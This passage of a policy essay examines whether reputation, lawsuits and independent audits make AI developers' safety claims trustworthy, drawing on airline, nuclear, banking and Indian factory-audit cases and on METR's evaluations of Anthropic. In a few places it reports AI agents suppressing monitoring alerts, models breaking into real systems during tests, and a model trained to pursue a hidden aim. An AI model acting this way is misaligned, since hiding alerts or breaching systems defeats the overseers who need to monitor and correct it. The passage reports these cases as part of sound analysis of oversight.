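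Lyon and Maxwell therefore warn that the threat of a backlash can make companies "clam up", especially good performers that know little about their own effects on the world. They propose making companies better informed. If the careful company learned 90 per cent of its results, silence would be worth only 0.57 to it, and it would usually publish both. The risk assessments that SB 53 requires could work the same way, because an AI developer that has to study a danger can't easily claim not to know about it.

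Scrutiny also seems to affect what real companies disclose. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters. This fits the prediction that pressure makes risky companies disclose more, though longer reports are not necessarily more honest. A study of thousands of companies in 46 countries, summarized on a London School of Economics blog, identified outside scrutiny as one of the main influences on whether companies published trivial environmental figures and left out the important ones.

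But scrutiny has not ended greenwashing. Lyon had expected it to decline and was surprised when it grew, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Business Professor Tom Lyon ’81 Tackles Corporate Accountability*. He now also studies "future washing", which grew out of companies' promises to reach net-zero emissions. Promises about the future are even harder to check than claims about the present, and much of what AI developers publish about safety consists of such promises.

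### What crashes cost airlines

Airlines are a good test of whether a market rewards actual safety, because crashes are widely reported. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) examined fatal accidents at American airlines between 1960 and 1985. After a crash, an airline's shares lost about 1 per cent of their value on average. For an airline worth $500 million, that is $5 million, far less than the harm done by a crash that kills a hundred people. Insurers paid most of the damages, which is one reason shareholders lost so little.

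Passengers also reacted weakly to crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that airlines lost hardly any demand after a crash before deregulation in 1978, and found only weak evidence that they lost any afterwards. Passengers may have reasoned correctly that one crash is little evidence of how safe an airline's next flight will be. Even so, airlines would have had little reason to fear that carelessness would lose them customers.

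Some airlines suffered much more. After a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people in 1996, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the airline for several months. ValuJet then merged with a smaller company, AirTran, and took its name. The regulator imposed the heaviest penalty, and the airline escaped some of the damage to its reputation by changing its name.

Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) compares profits and accidents at 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines went on to have more accidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller ones. Rose's data can't show which spending the airlines had cut, but maintenance and training are obvious candidates because passengers can't see them. An AI developer short of money would be similarly tempted to cut the safety work that customers can't see.

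### Why airlines rarely advertise safety

Airlines advertise their seats, food and punctuality, but they seldom claim to be safer than a named rival. They usually say that they do not compete on safety. In the 1988 film *Rain Man*, a character who has memorized the history of air crashes refuses to fly with any airline except Qantas. Several airlines cut the scene from their in-flight version, but Qantas kept it.

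An airline that breaks the custom against advertising safety may lose passengers. Suppose two airlines carry 500 passengers each, and one advertises that it crashes less often. The advertisement wins 20 passengers from the rival but also reminds people of crashes, so 60 stay at home, half of them customers of each airline. The advertiser ends up with 490 passengers, 10 fewer than before. Its rival ends up with 450, which gives it a strong reason to run a similar advertisement.

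The claim would also be hard to prove. Suppose the safer airline has one fatal crash in every 10 million flights, the other has one in every 5 million, and each makes half a million flights a year. Over ten years, the more dangerous airline has a 53 per cent chance of matching or beating the safer one's record. Even an honest comparison of their records would therefore fail, more often than not, to show passengers which airline was safer. A single crash would also make the safer airline's advertisement embarrassing.

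Airlines sometimes hint that they are safer than their rivals. Virgin Atlantic painted the slogan "4 Engines 4 Longhaul" on its Airbus A340s when rivals were crossing oceans with two engines. It later replaced those planes with twin-engined ones, so the slogan was a poor guide to how dangerous the airline thought two engines were.

AI developers have no custom against comparing their safety with their competitors'. When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, partly for allegedly misleading the public about safety, the company replied that it had "industry-leading" protections for young users "that many other AI products lack", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). An airline would be unlikely to answer a complaint about its maintenance by saying that other airlines maintain their planes worse. Airlines also follow the same detailed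 safety rules, so passengers can assume that every airline meets a fairly high minimum. Buyers of AI can't assume that yet, so comparative claims are more useful to them but also harder to trust.

### Customers and the Pentagon dispute

The clearest case of an AI developer losing business over a safety stand is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the government's classified networks.

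The refusal was expensive in the way Spence's model requires. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and the label threatened its sales to other military suppliers. A company that didn't care how the military used its models would have had no reason to risk that business. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics pointed out that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens. The refusal was therefore evidence that Anthropic cared how its models were used, but it may have done little to limit what the military could do with AI.

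Consumers appeared to approve. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the dispute. Axios took this as a sign that putting competition ahead of safety may not win customers.

The chart is weak evidence that buyers will pay for safety. Downloading a free app takes almost no effort, the dispute was widely covered in the news, and some people may have downloaded the app as a political protest. The ranking also doesn't show how many of the new users stayed or subscribed.

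The approval also had little to do with how likely Anthropic's models were to cause a catastrophe. About a week earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause. Under the revised policy, it promises to delay development only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". That change might have made people who chose an AI company for its precautions hesitate, but it was far less visible than the public quarrel with the Pentagon, and the app still rose.

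Better evidence would come from an experiment in which buyers chose between equally capable models with different safety records and prices, or from sales data before and after an accident. The available sales data are only suggestive. In October, less than three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the states that sued OpenAI put ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot market at nearly half. OpenAI had clearly kept many customers, but a single figure can't show how many it lost.

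Customers have more reason to pay for safety that protects them than for safety that mostly protects other people. A law firm that uses a chatbot suffers directly if the chatbot leaks a client's secrets or invents a court case, so it should be willing to pay for a more reliable one. The firm would bear only a tiny part of the harm if a chatbot helped someone carry out a biological attack. Competition for customers could therefore make AI products more reliable in daily use without doing much to prevent the catastrophes that SB 53 covers.

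### Recruits and investors

Recruits can test a company's claims better than customers can, because they will soon work there. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to controlling AI systems smarter than people, which appealed to researchers who worried about that problem. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led the work with Ilya Sutskever, resigned, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

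Exaggerating to recruits is therefore risky, since a disappointed researcher can take years of expertise to a rival. But employees can warn others only if they are free to speak. Until that same month, OpenAI asked departing staff to agree never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the condition after Vox reported it. Employees who own shares also gain from their company's growth, which may make them slower to complain.

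Investors receive the most carefully written claims, because securities law lets them sue over a misleading share offering. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. In its filing that month, it warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes the warning in a private lawsuit, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*.

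The warning did not put buyers off. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the sale raised more than $81 billion, the most ever for a first sale of shares, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A public statement the day before had drawn attention to the risks Anthropic was taking, and by 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. (The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, organized the statement.)

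Investors may have believed the warning and still been enthusiastic. Shareholders can lose only what they paid, while other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so a share price can reflect the danger to the company and still leave out most of the danger to everyone else. Companies also routinely list every risk they can think of in such filings, since omitting one may lead to a lawsuit and including it does them almost no harm. Careful and careless developers would therefore probably write much the same warning.

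### Governments and the charge that danger sells

Developers also present themselves to governments as responsible companies that want regulation. How much this reveals about their safety depends on the law they support. Complying with SB 53 costs a large developer little, so a careless company could easily support it too. Support for a law that let inspectors stop a release would reveal more, because a careless company would have much more to lose from it.

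Companies may also want a rule to bind their rivals. In August 2026 Meta agreed to make Facebook and Instagram safer for children as part of an $18 billion settlement, and quickly urged competitors to adopt similar measures. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that OpenAI has made a similar appeal. As with OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53, a company may want its rivals to take on a burden that it must bear anyway. Such a rule could still protect children, so the motive isn't a good reason to reject it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained to Axios that AI companies had stalled broad regulation for years, and that they would face less pressure to race today if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law.

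Some critics think AI companies are advertising the danger of their products instead of their safety. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions of this charge. The first is that warnings about extinction make AI seem capable enough to do office work. The second is that these warnings distract journalists from plagiarism and water use. The third is that if AI is considered too dangerous for most companies to build, governments may leave it to a few well-connected ones.

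Alexander argues that all three are clearly false. Researchers outside the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The companies' heads also gave these warnings before they had AI companies. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

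This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a sincere warning can still help sales. As early as 2015, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. The survey was about AI in general, so it can't confirm a company's claim that its latest model is too dangerous to release.

A restricted release is more informative than a warning if it costs the company income. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it to produce deceptive text. Critics accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had no paying customers for GPT-2, so it lost little income from the delay, which brought it a good deal of attention. A company gives up income when it keeps a finished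 product from willing buyers for nine months, but it may not when it sells the product only to a few large customers at a high price.

The companies' warnings are also now being used against them in court, which the critics' theory doesn't predict. Four advocacy groups brought the suit that quotes Anthropic's filing, and they want a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint relies heavily on the companies' own words, quoting Altman's remarks, an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. If the warnings were only advertising, the companies would now have good reason to stop issuing them.

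### Lawsuits over safety claims

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of a frontier model or about how its developer manages them. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The largest fine, $1 million per violation, is small compared with what a good reputation is worth to these companies. If a false claim brought in an extra $100 million in sales, a company certain to be fined for a single violation would still come out $99 million ahead. The ban covers only catastrophic risk, so it doesn't apply to a claim that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers.

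Older consumer laws cover much more. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against advertising claims that would mislead a reasonable customer about something important, and it expects advertisers to have evidence for factual claims beforehand. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and what they told users and parents about the risks. These orders don't accuse the companies of anything, but a company that has to hand over its test results has a good reason to compare them with its advertisements.

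Most of the lawsuits over deceptive safety claims have come from the states. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of states was investigating the company. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All eight except Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

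The states allege not only that ChatGPT harmed people but also that OpenAI led the public to believe ChatGPT had been through adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety for profit. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said that the leading AI companies must not deceive customers "in their rush for market share", according to *Nebraska Attorney General sues OpenAI, creator of ChatGPT, for harming children* (Adams, 2026).

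OpenAI has much more at stake in Arkansas's lawsuit than it would under SB 53. The state is suing under its deceptive trade practices law and a children's privacy law, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). It seeks $10,000 for each violation and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person. The total would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If it found 100,000, the basic fines alone would come to $1 billion. Arkansas also wants to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. A suit about advertising could thus lead to stricter control over development than any American AI law provides.

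OpenAI answers that ChatGPT has protections for different ages and that no system can be perfect. It also says states should make policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, so the allegations may all concern earlier events. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that some of the new version's protections didn't work as intended.

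California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in followed on 16 November and also alleges deception. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

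### Truer claims or fewer

A penalty for false claims can make even a cheap claim informative. In the example at the start of this section, both companies paid 1 to say they were safe and hoped to gain 10. Suppose a court will fine a company 20 for a false claim and catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time. The unsafe company's expected cost rises to 13, which is more than it hopes to gain, so it stops making the claim. If the court wrongly fines a safe company 10 per cent of the time, that company's expected cost is only 3, so it keeps making the claim, and outsiders have reason to believe it.

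But this works only if the safe company can be fairly sure that a court will find its claim true. If it faced a 50 per cent chance of the fine, its expected cost would be 11 and it would stay silent too. AI developers often lack that certainty because they can't reliably predict how their models will behave. They resemble Lyon and Maxwell's careful company, which knew too little about its own results to risk publishing them.

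The recent suits could also discourage candour. According to Boone, California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own report that AI agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and on its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced her state's suit by quoting Altman's remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. To prove deception, a state has to show what the company knew, and the company's own reports are the easiest place to look, so cautious lawyers might well advise other developers to publish less.

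Some companies may respond with vaguer claims about safety. American courts usually hold that no reasonable customer relies on a general boast such as "we put safety first", but a claim that a model passed a particular test can be proved false. That gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer the boast, even though the test result would be more informative to customers.

Developers could instead obtain better evidence before they make safety claims. Neely, a former lawyer who advises companies on AI, points out in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026) that someone will eventually test a safety claim, and that an independent evaluator is cheaper than a court. Anthropic announced in October that it had given outside evaluators nearly as much access as its own risk teams have. This is closer to the inspection in Spence's model than to a statement.

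The summaries that SB 53 requires limit how little large developers can say about catastrophic risks. The summaries don't cover the everyday harms in the states' complaints, so developers are most likely to drop their claims about those harms.

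## Arrangements that reward actual safety

Lawsuits punish false safety claims after the fact, often after an accident. American airlines, nuclear power plants and large banks also answer to outsiders who look for problems beforehand, and all three industries have become safer since this oversight began. Other things changed in the same years, so the oversight explains only part of the improvement. An experiment with factory auditors in India gives much stronger evidence that the design of a check matters.

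### Near misses in aviation

Fatal airline crashes are too rare to reveal most hazards, but harmless mistakes are common. The people who make those mistakes know the most about them but also have the most to lose by admitting them. The FAA therefore began in the late 1990s to let pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others report their own errors without punishment, according to its *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

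In 2017, for example, an airline crew mistakenly landed on a taxiway and reported it. The pilots explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. A crew that feared losing its licences might have said nothing, and the next crew could have made the same mistake. Despite this protection, the FAA still takes legal action over reckless conduct, flagrant violations and refusals to correct a problem.

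The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 to act on such information. The team studies accidents and reports, then agrees on remedies that airlines can adopt voluntarily. By 2018 it had agreed on more than 100 remedies. FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks the team identified, and they may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't.

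Since 2007 airlines have also pooled their safety data. Suppose a hazard causes a near miss once in 200,000 flights. An airline with 50,000 flights a year would see one every four years and might dismiss it as a fluke, but a pool of 10 million flights would contain 50 a year. The actual pool draws on operators that account for 99 per cent of American airline flights. According to NBAA, a trade association for business aviation, the pool contains no names, so a member can compare itself with the industry but not with a particular rival.

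One of the first discoveries from the pool concerned an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The alarm had nearly eliminated one kind of crash, so crash records alone would not have revealed a problem with it. But voluntary reports showed that it sometimes sounded for no good reason and that pilots were becoming desensitized to it. Analysts worked out what set off the false alarms, and two remedies reduced them.

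The team aimed to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 per cent in ten years. The FAA puts the fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008 at 83 per cent, but it credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities as well as the team. If the risk had already been falling by 7 per cent a year, it would have dropped by about half over the decade without the team. The team and other new factors would still account for a large further fall, from 48 per cent of the original risk to 17 per cent.

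Pooled data prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters came close to each other 15,214 times near Reagan National Airport in Washington, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American crashes. The FAA had not moved the helicopter route when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near the airport in January 2025, killing 67 people.

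### Inspection and insurance at nuclear plants

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released little radiation, but after it, a second accident anywhere could have turned the public against every company that owned a reactor. Before the end of the year, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how INPO changed the industry.

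INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants and spends much of its visit watching people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, where a bad rating is embarrassing. The companies pay for INPO jointly, so a plant can't choose a more lenient inspector.

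The companies also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and charges more to insure poorly rated plants. Federal law gives the companies a further financial stake in one another's safety. If an accident harms the public and the plant's own insurance runs out, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, up to a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor.

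INPO criticized the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's top executives left. Private pressure seems to have worked best when a regulator could close the plant.

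Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO was not the only cause, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the protesters who learned enough engineering to identify faults at individual plants. From the late 1990s, many plants also began selling electricity at market prices, so every day out of service cost their owners more.

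The record also has gaps. In the 1990s POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, complained that the NRC had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that plant operators claimed to have made. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had almost eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

The chemical industry also tried to police itself after a disaster. In 1984, a gas leak at an American-owned pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989, the American chemical companies' trade association began a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes of good practice on pollution, accidents and other matters. But at first no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association set no explicit penalty for ignoring them.

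Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. A careless company could easily get the benefit of the program's name, so outsiders could learn hardly anything from membership.

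In later research, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger agreed that the programme had not reduced pollution, but found that it had cut accidents at members' plants by more than half. One possible reason is that an explosion, like a nuclear meltdown, brings bad publicity to the whole industry, while a small increase in pollution doesn't.

### Bank tests that the regulator writes

In early 2009 investors didn't know which American banks could survive the financial crisis, and few trusted the banks' own estimates. The Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated how much the 19 largest would lose in a deeper recession and published the results for each bank. Ten needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. Congress made such tests a regular requirement the following year.

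In these "stress tests", the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession, collects detailed data on each bank's loans and investments, and uses its own models to estimate the losses. A bank therefore can't do what the German banks did and improve its result by adjusting its own risk model. Suppose a bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets falls by 3 percentage points in the test, and the bank plans to pay dividends worth another 0.5 points. It must then hold a buffer of 3.5 points above the basic minimum of 4.5%. The buffer can't fall below 2.5 points, but above that floor a slightly worse result raises the requirement only slightly, so the bank has no sharp threshold to avoid.

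The largest banks' main capital ratio rose from about 5.5 per cent in early 2009 to about 12.5 per cent in 2017. Stricter international capital rules took effect in the same period, and banks would probably have rebuilt some of their capital anyway.

Banks have long wanted to see the Federal Reserve's models in full. This is reasonable, because they can't challenge errors in a secret model or plan for its results, and outside experts might find mistakes if they could see it. But a bank that knows the model can buy assets whose risk the model underestimates. If all the banks buy the same ones, they may get into trouble together.

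The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guarantee American mortgages, published its whole model for testing them in 2001, then left the estimates in it unchanged while mortgage lending became riskier. Both companies were still passing the test shortly before the government had to rescue them in 2008. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, who studied the failure, blamed the outdated estimates and a scenario that was too mild. Publication didn't cause either fault, but a regulator that must consult the public on every change to a formula will change it less often.

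In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models behind its bank stress tests and invite comments on them. Michael Barr, a member of its board, warned that this would make the tests easier to game. But even a secret test can miss a danger that its designers didn't imagine. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after interest rates rose sharply. It was not yet required to take the test, and the main scenarios at the time assumed that rates would fall.

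An AI developer that knows the exact questions in a safety test can train its model to answer them. As with the banks, an evaluator could publish which dangers it tests for and how it scores the results, but keep the questions secret and replace them often.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high potential for pollution to hire outside auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed qualifications, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and would lose their licence for a false report. But the factory chose and paid the auditor.

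Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, would have cost the auditor about 40,000. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat.

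They chose about half of the factories at random and changed four things in their audits over two years. They assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the more accurate half of auditors earning 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

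Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for dust and soot in the air, but the engineers' measurements showed that 41 per cent did. Auditors seem to have preferred figures just below the limit, which looked compliant without being suspiciously good. The table shows the share of dust readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' re-checks |
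|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

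Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of that gap, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

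Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. More honest reports changed the behaviour only of factories that were likely to face serious penalties. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

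Duflo and her colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer one auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them. The benefits seem to have exceeded the costs (roughly $7,300 and $1,300 per factory), though both figures depend on strong assumptions.

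When a developer chooses its own auditor, the auditor can lose business by reporting honestly. Suppose an auditor makes $200,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years unless it writes an unfavorable report. An honest but unfavorable report would then cost it $1 million. If re-checks catch a fifth of false reports, the penalty for one must exceed $5 million to make honesty worthwhile. If somebody else assigns the auditor, an honest report costs it no business, and a much smaller penalty would be enough.

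### Four things that make a check work

These cases differ in who pays the checker, what the checker can see, who learns the result, and what happens after a bad one.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker sees | Who learns the result | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | All the companies jointly | The plant and its staff at work | Chief executives, the insurer and the NRC | Embarrassment, higher premiums, closer attention from the NRC |
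| Bank stress tests | The regulator does the test itself | Detailed data on loans and investments | Everyone | A higher capital requirement |
| Gujarat's new system | A central fund pays; chance decides | Air and waste water | The state regulator | A fine, closure or loss of electricity |
| Responsible Care at first | Each company assessed itself | Its own records | Mainly the trade association | No explicit penalty |

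INPO's ratings are secret and the stress tests' results are public, yet both arrangements seem to work. In both cases, someone who can penalize the company reads the results. An AI developer's secrets therefore need not prevent a useful inspection, as long as the inspector can report the details to a body with power over the developer.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave deep access to evaluators from METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR staff now have company computers and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

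METR's earlier work shows how limited an outside evaluation can be. In September, METR (2026) assessed whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR could also test the model for ten business days. It took no fee, but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

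In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report, because METR had agreed to the review before it gained its new access. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

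The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that were not public, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The publication of these criticisms suggests that Anthropic did not control the reviewers. But it could have blocked publication, and another company that agrees to such terms might block a critical review.

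METR had much more access for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rivals. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on anything missing, but readers can't check most of its reasons.

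The same work produced a disagreement over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning level the company set itself for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe in July was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed that level. Outsiders seldom get such an opinion on a company's judgement of its own models. But no American law requires Anthropic to accept METR's view, or to show the missing evidence to a regulator who could act on it.

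Preparing records for METR, an outside organization, has already helped Anthropic find an incident that its own search had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering records for METR, the company found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might eventually have found the fourth case without METR's involvement.

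Access matters because an evaluator who can only question a model may miss what is wrong with it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result is what one would expect.

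Deeper access also puts secrets at greater risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting only part of an audit team read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. Software could also summarize information too sensitive to share directly. Companies already let financial auditors and possible buyers see valuable secrets, though stolen model weights could do more harm than leaked accounts. Outside testing can also cause accidents. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

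METR has a better payment arrangement than Gujarat's old auditors did. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to keep its access, and even an evaluator that charges nothing can lose access if it becomes too critical. A law that guaranteed access would remove that threat.

### Auditors for every developer

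Six companies' promise to hire auditors under the White House accord is a weaker version of the same idea. Each company picks its own auditor, as factories did under the old system in Gujarat. Auditors in Gujarat could at least check pollution against legal limits. Reputation may keep AI auditors more honest, because journalists and rivals will read their reports closely. But Duflo's group notes that reputation has not always been enough, even among the few large firms that audit American companies' accounts.

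Congress is considering a stronger measure, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to bring outside evaluators into their development process. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that such a law would achieve much more if a public body assigned the evaluators and developers paid for them through a common fund.

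Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in the same article that outside evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise". Bogen argued that it also needs agreed measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders when a model fails, and a duty to fix the fault. An evaluator who can only make recommendations is in the same position as INPO was at Peach Bottom before the NRC stepped in. American developers can generally still release a model over an evaluator's objections.

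Brundage's group proposes other ways to keep audits from becoming a formality. Auditors would choose their own methods and criteria, examine the whole company as well as its models, and withdraw a conclusion once the facts behind it changed. The group's report defines four levels of assurance, from the lowest, which matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells auditors, to the highest, at which auditors could rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so the group recommends the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Several of the report's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, such as METR, and would gain work and influence from the plan.

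Their report also calls for a body to check the auditors' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. It models this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after large accounting frauds. The board's inspections show the need for re-checks. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46 per cent of the company audits they examined, although they partly target audits likely to have problems.

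The shortage of qualified people may be harder to solve than the lack of rules. If each of the six companies in the accord had an embedded team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 evaluators with rare skills, plus people to check their work. AI companies want to hire the same people and can usually pay more. Brundage and his colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors, which protects independence but worsens the shortage in the short run. Good pay from a common fund would help, as it probably did in Gujarat.

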